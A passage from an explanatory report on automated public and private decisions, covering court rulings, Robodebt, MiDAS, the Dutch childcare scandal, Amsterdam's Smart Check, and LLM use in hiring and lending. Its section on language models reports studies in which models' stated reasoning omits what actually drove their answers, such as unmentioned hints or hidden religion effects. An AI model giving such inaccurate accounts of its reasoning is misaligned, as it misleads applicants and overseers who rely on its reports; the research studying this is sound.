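| Federal Court of Canada, Haghshenas | Only the officer's reasons | No | An officer had made a reasonable decision |
| Dutch data protection authority, Uber | General information in advance | Not the issue it decided | No human intervention, and too little information |

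Courts tended to ask for material that could be checked when the complaint was about a whole system, as with AERIUS, SyRI and facial recognition. They paid more attention to an intelligible account when individuals wanted to know why they had received a particular result, as the Italian teachers did. The main exception is Houston, where individual teachers had a general account of the method but needed a way to find a mistake in the calculation.

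The courts also disagreed about who should suffer when a supplier keeps its method secret. In Wisconsin, it was the defendant. In Houston, Italy and England, the judges held that a supplier's secrecy did not excuse a public body from its own duties. Public bodies therefore have a strong reason to obtain access to the method before they buy a system, since a court may later stop them from relying on that system.

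Almost all of these rulings concern public bodies. Challenges to private companies rely more on data protection, consumer or discrimination law, and they have become more common. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. It would still be hard to make the invented lender show, as the police in *Bridges* had to, that it had tested its pass mark before using it.

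## In known failures, would an explanation have exposed the fault?

Investigators and journalists have reconstructed what went wrong in four government benefit systems: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan, the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Smart Check in Amsterdam. Their accounts let us ask whether an honest explanation or a review of the records would have exposed each fault sooner.

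Four well-documented cases can show that one standard sometimes exposes a fault the other misses, but not how often this happens. Three of the four became scandals, so investigators searched the records far more thoroughly than a routine review would have. Knowing what went wrong also makes it much easier to pick out the document that reveals the fault. The cases leave out faults that nobody has found and most faults that officials corrected quickly. All four systems checked benefit claims for public bodies, so they are weaker evidence about banks and employers.

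### Robodebt: a year's earnings divided by 26

Robodebt was a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight while on benefit with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person either did not explain why or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

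Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit. They correctly report no income while on benefit, so they owe nothing. The system, however, averages the year's A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 in each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty, which the department at first often added automatically, raises the bill to A$6,435.

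The fault lay in the policy, so the software could follow its instructions perfectly and still produce false debts. Australian law tied benefits to what people actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later examined how the scheme went ahead anyway. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

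The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the department left its compliance team's phone number out of the first letters so that people would respond online. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who had claimed benefit only when he had no work. The system showed him his annual earnings, and he confirmed them because they were correct. He then received a debt of A$3,777.43, which fell to zero after he supplied more information about when he had earned the money.

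Explaining the rule would have exposed this fault almost at once. If the department had told Mr S that it assumed he earned the same amount every fortnight, he could have replied that he did not. Another complainant, Ms D, realised in November 2016 that the department had averaged her income, and her debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 on the evidence of her payslips. But the explanation had to include the averaging. If the department had said only that the debt arose because an employer reported more income than the claimant did, it would have named the most important input but concealed the mistake.

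Even an explanation that mentions averaging can leave people with the wrong impression. Two years after Glenn recommended clearer letters, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019) found that the department's letters still did not explain the consequences properly. The department was testing a flyer about a woman called Susan, who earned A$2,000, A$800 and A$500 in three fortnights on benefit. She would repay A$1,015 with averaging and A$995 with her exact earnings, a difference of only A$20 because she worked in all three fortnights. Her example did not show that averaging might create a debt of thousands of dollars for someone who had earned nothing while on benefit. The Ombudsman's office, which had suggested including an example, thought the new letter and flyer would be good enough.

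### Who knew about the averaging

By January 2017, Australian newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main welfare organisation had written to the minister about averaging. The scheme still continued for almost three more years. An explanation could have exposed the fault sooner, but exposure alone probably would not have ended the scheme.

The department usually responded to challenges one at a time. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaged income could not prove that a debt existed. The department followed the tribunal's order in each case but ignored the reasoning, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. Anyone who could have read them together would have seen that the method was at fault.

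Internal records could have settled the question of legality in 2017, since they included the lawyers' 2014 warning. The Ombudsman looked into legality that year and had access to key documents. The Department of Social Services first gave his office a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, without the warning. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the warning but falsely said that the design had since changed to meet it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

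The Ombudsman's review probably helped to prolong the scheme. Glenn reported that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, and ministers cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Royal Commission found that it had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Yet in the same report Glenn described five cases, including Mr S's, in which the debt shrank or disappeared after correction, and noted that the department had never modelled how many debts averaging would overstate. Glenn had evidence that the method was unreliable but did not question its legality in the report.

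The averaging stopped only after two court cases. In the first, brought in 2019, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. In September that year the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government stopped raising debts on that basis. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission then established who had known what, using over 958,000 documents that the government had to produce.

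The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both explanation and reviewability for automated government decisions. It said departments should explain in plain language how the process works and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms, and that a public body should have the power to audit the systems.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used averaging to support a more serious accusation. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings against claimants, many without a person making the decision. The agency often averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks in which they had truthfully reported no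 wages.

There were therefore two faults, one in the calculation and one in the decision to let software treat a mismatch as fraud. A wrong wage figure might justify a question to the employer, but it doesn't show whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone.

The agency also failed to explain its accusations properly. State auditors concluded in April 2016 that it needed to better inform people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Poor notices in 2014 kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

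Appeals, local journalists and auditors exposed the problem, and the state then re-examined old cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that a review of some of them had found 93% to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applies to findings made by the computer system. The reviewed cases may not have been typical of all 53,633.

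A later count gave a lower figure. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of a different total of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, about 4,950 cases, the original finding relied on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages for each week. A reversal therefore means the agency could not prove fraud, and a few of these claimants may still have cheated.

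The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A class action by people it had accused ended in a $20 million settlement, announced in 2022. In December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace its old computer system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

A good notice would have exposed the averaging to anyone who received it, just by listing the weeks in question and the $500 the agency believed the person had earned in each. But claimants would still have had to read the notice and appeal before the deadline, and each successful appeal would have corrected only one case.

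Reviewing the files would have exposed the fault more quickly. If 93% of the computer's findings were wrong, an inspector who checked three at random would have had a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.07³). The inspector would have needed only the employers' weekly wage records, not the source code or a theory of how MiDAS worked. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, but a rate that low should have prompted someone to check a few files.

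### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often thousands of euros each. It used a risk classification model, which scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). According to IAPP, the model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators.

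One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty found that people without it received higher risk scores (Dutch News, 2021). Officials also kept and used data on Dutch citizens with a second nationality. The data protection authority found that officials did not need these data to assess applications, fight organised fraud or classify risk, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Enforcement Tracker).

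The model only selected applications for closer attention, and much of the harm came from what people did before and after that. The tax authority kept a blacklist of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reported that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put somebody on the list, and that nobody could get off it. Being on the list raised a person's risk score for childcare benefits, according to the AI Incident Database.

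The repayment rule was even harsher. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of its own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The Raad van State, which had demanded full disclosure of the nitrogen software in 2017, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

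Parents received demands for money but often no understandable reason why they were under suspicion, and some who asked for their files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament uncovered what had happened over several years. The data protection authority also investigated, but its chairman said the tax authority had misled it several times, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax authority at first denied having a register of people with dual nationality. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had hidden information, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

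An explanation would have exposed the discrimination if it had mentioned citizenship. A parent who learned that a Dutch passport would have lowered the score would have had strong grounds for a complaint without knowing anything else about the model. But the model used a few dozen indicators, so an official could truthfully have named income or family size instead. A list of the model's inputs would have been more reliable, because a reviewer would almost certainly have noticed "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". This check would have required only one page of documentation and someone outside the tax authority who insisted on seeing it.

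Neither standard would have done as much about the repayment rule. Parents could already see that the tax authority wanted everything back, and judges repeatedly reviewed the rule and thought the law required it. More information about the model would not have changed the judges' minds, although records showing how many families had lost everything over small discrepancies might have made the rule harder to defend.

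In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority found that the government's use of discriminatory algorithms had hardly changed, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Smart Check: a pilot that failed

Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat of these disasters when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a 2025 journalistic investigation, analysed the code and the city's documents and test results. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and have the model outperform its caseworkers.

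The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for people with and without Dutch citizenship were:

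| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears harsher on non-Dutch applicants by every measure in the table except the last, which shows it as harsher on Dutch citizens. The city chose the measure in the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it recorded its reasons. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

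To correct this, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among people who had not needed it. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the test data.

Between June and August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the model.

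Explanations would not have exposed any of this. Even if the city had told each applicant how much each of the 15 inputs added to the score, a woman could not have seen from her own breakdown that the model was wrong more often about women than about men.

Reading the documents would not have exposed the fault either. Before the pilot ended, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at picking out applications to investigate. A reviewer who had only the earlier test results might well have agreed. The fault appeared when the city used the model on new applicants and compared its flags with what investigators found.

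Smart Check is therefore evidence that review can work before a system does widespread harm, if the review includes a live trial and someone is willing to act on the result. Australia also ran pilots of Robodebt in 2015. Only about 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, so officials could have predicted that the system would average the income of most of the others. The department launched the full scheme without properly evaluating the pilots.

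Amsterdam's trial exposed real applicants to investigations for three months. The city judged its own system, and no court or regulator made it stop. Lighthouse Reports had requested the code and documents in January 2023, so officials knew that outsiders would examine their work, but it is unclear whether this influenced the decision to stop. The journalists had to rely on totals calculated by the city, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual files. The city also could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

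Shelving the model left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate. They had their own bias, having wrongly investigated women more often than men. The city discovered this only because it needed something to compare the model with.

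## What changes with language models and outside suppliers?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the two Dutch systems applied written rules or calculated a score, and none wrote reasons for a decision. A large language model, which generates text in response to instructions, can produce both a decision and written reasons for it. An employer can have one read a CV, recommend whether to interview the applicant, and write a paragraph justifying the recommendation. That paragraph resembles the explanation Mary Louis never received, but it may not describe what produced the recommendation. The employer may also have bought the software from one firm, which rents the model from another, so several companies may hold records of a single decision.

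### Why a stated reason can mislead

A language model builds its output piece by piece, using calculations that people cannot read directly. If someone asks it why it rejected a CV, it generates more text in the same way, and there is no guarantee that this text describes the calculations behind the rejection. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it can leave out other influences.

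Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful account of how a model reached its answer. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must really depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it had partly used a memorised pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the pattern.

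Other researchers have put a hint suggesting an answer into a question and checked whether the model's output mentioned using it. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem, and the exam questions used in them are not much like job applications.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning cited the attribute. They called an influence hidden if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

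Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. For two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In the hiring test, several models favoured women, or applicants whose names suggested they were Black, by about 3 to 5 points without citing gender or race.

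These effects are small, and about a third have confidence intervals that include zero. In most of the other combinations of model and attribute, the reasoning did cite the attribute. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence that this failure occurs than of how common it is now. But a refused applicant could not have detected the failure by reading the reason, because the debt ratio was in the file and was a legitimate consideration.

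### Testing the reason by changing the file

The researchers found the religion effect only because they ran the same application twice with one sentence changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test, and a full investigation typically cost $1 to $2. In one case, they found that Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about what a short piece of code would do. After they renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

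The researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help an AI system predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The AI system predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier experiments to find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they may still be useful to auditors. But for now, a reviewer will probably learn more about a particular refusal by running altered versions of the application than by looking inside the model.

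This strengthens the case for the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for applicants, but also complicates it, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a reviewer runs a rejected CV 30 times and the model rejects it 18 times. The applicant then knows that the rejection was close to chance, which they could not have learned from the stated reason.

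### True reasons that don't help

An organisation can avoid part of this problem by making the decision with fixed rules and using a language model only to explain it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how well that works. The study used seven sets of rules, four governing access to computer systems and three based on US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals in invented cases. Because the rules were exact, a program could calculate whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal.

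In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. Gemma-4-12B's explanation that their assets were too high was correct, but if the family had reduced their assets and applied again, the home would still have excluded them.

In general, suppose a refusal has grounds R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ, each a smallest set of changeable facts that is enough to cause it. An explanation that cites the facts C can lead to a different result only if C includes at least one fact from every ground:

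C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

For the family, R₁ contains the assets and R₂ contains the home. The explanation cited only the assets, so it missed R₂.

The results for refusals with more than one reason varied widely:

| Models | Explanations citing facts that could reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |
| Four open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
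| Eleven open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |

Four open models' scores rose from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99% when the models reasoned before answering. When there were four or more separate grounds, even the frontier models averaged only 84%.

Checking that the reasons are true doesn't catch explanations that fail to help the applicant. Arunkumar had three models grade the explanations, and they rated 84% to 89% as correct or nearly correct. These ratings depended little on whether the explanation showed how to get a different decision. When the models instead judged whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader almost always ranked a useful explanation above a useless one, though the weakest was much less reliable. An auditor who samples refusal letters should therefore ask what would happen if the applicant acted on the reasons given.

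Some of the remedies take little effort. Instructing 14 open models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised their scores by 14 to 61 percentage points. Three smaller models did best, averaging 95%, when the prompt listed every ground for refusal, calculated from the rules. An organisation can supply that list only if it has access to the rules. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58%.

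The measure is generous because it counts an explanation as a success if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice, followed exactly, worked in only 8% to 56% of cases. The cases were invented, so they can't show how often real refusals have several grounds.

Arunkumar's test concerns getting a better result next time, but a similar problem arises when someone contests a past decision. An applicant who proves that one ground was based on a false record gains nothing if the letter left out a second ground that still stands.

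### A new record for public agencies

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a record designed for AI that assists these agencies. Caputo argues that asking an agency to explain an AI-assisted decision in the traditional way invites a convincing explanation made up afterwards, and that courts should instead look at how the agency tested and supervised the system.

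The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the official record of its decisions, in more detail where the stakes are higher. It would cover:

- what the system does, and whether staff ever overrule it
- where the data came from, and any known gaps
- test results for different groups and types of case, and attempts to make the system fail
- how the agency will notice if performance declines
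- what explanations the system can produce for single decisions, and their known limits
- every change to the system, and the officials responsible for it
- the supplier's terms, including audit rights and anything it keeps secret

Much of this amounts to reviewability, but Caputo attaches legal consequences to it. The agency would have to give notice and explain the expected impact if an update significantly changed approval rates, the factors that drive decisions, or the effect on particular groups. A change like the invented lender's new pass mark would probably qualify, because it turned approvals into refusals. Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying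 a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

The proposal assumes there are enough competent auditors. Caputo would use units inside each agency alongside the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and a central reviewer for high-impact systems, and accepts that outside auditors would need more technical staff. The proposal also assumes that the resources needed to check AI systems will grow more slowly than the systems' complexity. Caputo says that if this proves false, the dossier will only add paperwork and the proposal will have failed.

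The article suggests, more speculatively, that researchers may eventually be able to verify a model's aims and reasoning by examining its internals. Caputo proposes using interpretability tools now to detect whether retraining has changed how a system reasons. Karvonen and colleagues' results are a reason not to depend on these tools for that purpose. An agency could instead run the old and new versions on the same past cases and compare the decisions.

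Deference to audits could also disadvantage individuals. An audit may correctly find that a system is accurate in 98% of cases, but a person among the other 2% would still have to identify the flaw that affected them. They would also need the log of their own case, because the dossier describes the system as a whole.

### One job application, five firms

A supply chain can separate control of a decision from knowledge of how it was made. In an invented example, a hospital buys recruitment software that scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the hospital rejects anyone who scores below 70. One company converts uploaded CVs into plain text. The software vendor sends the text, with instructions, to a language model that another company developed and that runs on a cloud provider's computers.

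On 9 June the developer releases a new version of the model, and the vendor adopts it without testing it on old applications. The next day an applicant's CV scores 67, when the old version would have given it 74. The rejection letter correctly says that the applicant has little recent experience with scheduling software.

| Firm | What it controls | What records it holds | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
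| CV converter | How the CV becomes text | The original file and the converted text | Whether the text left anything out |
| Model developer | Training and new versions | Training and test records, and a list of changes | How the model generally behaves, but not this decision |
| Cloud provider | The computers | Times of requests and technical logs | When the model ran |
| Software vendor | The instructions and the scoring scale | The instructions, the score and the model's stated reason | How the software used the model |
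| Hospital | The job requirements, the pass mark and the final decision | The pass mark, the recruiter's actions and the letter | Why it chose 70, and whether anyone read the CV |

The hospital can reverse the decision but knows little about the score. The developer knows most about the model but never sees who gets an interview. If the hospital notices fewer people passing, it may conclude that the applicants have become weaker.

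An investigator would have to match the hospital's decision to the vendor's log and the developer's list of changes, then run the CV several times on each version. That would work only if the vendor had recorded the version and the developer had kept the old one. Logs from different firms share times and reference numbers, but what Chappidi and colleagues call records about a system, such as test results, are harder to assemble because each firm tests its own part. Here, nobody tested whether a pass mark of 70 still suited the new version.

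### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that US laws against employment discrimination did not cover it because it only supplied software.

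The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let Mobley's discrimination case against Workday go ahead. Federal anti-discrimination laws also cover an employer's "agents", and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the court accepted that spreadsheets and email programs are different because nobody delegates responsibility to them.

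The judge had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. Those employers would not have intended to discriminate, so it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law covered the vendor. In SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice worried about a similar gap between the bank and the credit agency.

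In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. More than 15,000 people have joined. A ruling in June 2026 also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

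Workday's latest arguments depend heavily on how the work was divided. It says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This could suggest that the software made little difference, but Workday is summarizing the applicants' own statements, not comparing similar candidates.

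Better explanations would do little to settle these points. Applicants cannot ask why a tool gave them a low score if they don't know whether it scored them. A log of the features that ran on each application would show whether it did. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. A log without ages would not show whether the tools disadvantaged older people.

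### What contracts and access rights can repair

Language models weaken explanation more than they weaken reviewability. A model can give a fluent, relevant reason that omits something that changed the result, and the reader has no way to tell. An organisation can still record the application, the instructions, the model's version and the output, and a reviewer can test the stated reason by running the case again. But a stored chain of thought reliably records only what the model wrote, so a reviewer should not treat it as a log of how the model reached its decision.

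Outside suppliers harm reviewability more than they harm explanation, because the records may exist without anyone being able to put them together. The hospital can at least still tell an applicant that software scored the CV, that the pass mark was 70 and that nobody read the application.

Contracts can solve some of these problems. Caputo recommends that agencies secure audit rights, access to data and the ability to move to another supplier. The hospital would also need the vendor to log which version of the model handled each application, give notice before changing models and rerun a fixed set of old applications after each change. The vendor would need matching promises from the developer, including one to keep old versions available for testing.

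A single hospital may struggle to get such terms. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so most customers have little power to negotiate alone. A contract between the hospital and its vendor also does not normally give applicants any rights. And a hospital that does not want to know about a problem can choose not to use its audit rights.

Legislation can grant access to firms that have no contract with the hospital. The AI Act will give supervisors this kind of access to providers of high-risk systems, and courts can order disclosure on terms that protect trade secrets. For language models, the right to run tests may be more useful than the right to inspect the code, because even researchers who could see a model's internal activity could not use it to predict what would change the model's behaviour.

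Regulators and courts can't obtain a log that nobody kept. Making vendors liable gives them a reason to test their products, but it may also discourage them from keeping records that could be used against them. A vendor that doesn't record whom its software scored can later say there is no evidence it scored anyone in particular. To prevent this, the law would have to require vendors to keep logs before any dispute begins.

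## What would let people challenge a decision effectively?

Suppose the invented lender keeps a log of every decision and sends each refused applicant an honest explanation. The applicant with the duplicate payment still has no loan, because neither the log nor the explanation requires anyone to change the decision. The applicant has to prove the mistake to somebody who can reverse the refusal. That person needs a standard for judging the complaint, and the lender has to act on the result.

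Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways in which a challenge can fail. The invented lender, SafeRent and the Houston school district provide examples:

| What goes wrong | Example | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A lender refuses a loan and gives no reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The lender blames missed payments but will not show its list of them | Access to data, comparable cases and tests |
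| Evidence without a forum | Mary Louis had landlord references, but Metropolitan did not accept appeals | A compulsory route of appeal |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer can reject an appeal without saying what would have made it succeed | Published standards and past decisions |
| Standards without a remedy | The Houston district would not recalculate a score even after finding a mistake | A duty to correct the result |

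Stewart treats these as stages, each depending on the one before. That is too strict for explanations. The hypothetical applicant could prove the duplicate from a list of payments without knowing the formula, but would still need someone to send the list to.

The outcome of a challenge can depend on which standard the reviewer applies. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which makes recommendations for government systems, warns that a program's criteria must not replace those in the law. If the legal test for a benefit is medical necessity, a reviewer should ask whether the claimant meets that test, not only whether the software applied its own criteria correctly. Similarly, in a lender's review, a landlord's reference matters if the reviewer asks whether the applicant is likely to repay, but not if the reviewer asks only whether the formula ran properly.

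### Winning with and without evidence

Stewart also collected 168 lawsuits, regulatory actions and similar disputes from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, and classified each by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant only outputs or overall patterns. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

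| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had some access to evidence, and one of the 11 in which they had none. In that one case, California reversed a mass lockout of unemployment claimants after a public outcry. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference when challengers had access to evidence, as 92% to 94% of them succeeded whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

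The six challenges that failed despite full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Challengers therefore need a law that allows their claim as well as evidence to support it.

Stewart does not claim that access causes success. Strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and many disputes never reach a court because lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove. A single researcher classified all the cases, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access for 47, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The comparison group of 11 is very small.

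The classification has deeper problems. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if they could not, which puts the better-argued cases in the group with access. The study counts SyRI as a case with full access, although the Dutch government refused to disclose its risk model and lost partly for that reason. It also counts the six platform cases as having full access, although courts dismissed them before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Three of the failures without access involve Uber and Lyft drivers whose claims ran into arbitration clauses, so their problem was where they could bring their claims. The successes include Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring tool after an internal audit.

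The figures therefore can't show how much difference evidence makes. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that people who cannot check a decision seldom win a challenge to it unless the court makes the organisation prove the decision was sound, as the court in The Hague did.

### Submitting a different application

Stewart wants people to be able to produce evidence without suing. Under a proposed right called counterfactual interrogation, someone whose application was refused with the help of software would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model used in their case. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. The organisation would return a score, a margin of uncertainty and a ranking for each one, but would not reveal how the model worked.

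This resembles the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. Because the applicant chooses which changes to try, the hypothetical lender could not steer them towards income.

In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name from "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" instead raises it to 0.58. Results like these would give Maria grounds for appeal and require the employer to justify the differences, though they would not reverse the rejection. If the employer had not kept the old version of the model, the presumption would be in Maria's favour.

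According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an applicant, then offered them an interview when they reapplied with a later date of birth. The company settled the agency's age discrimination case for $365,000 in 2023.

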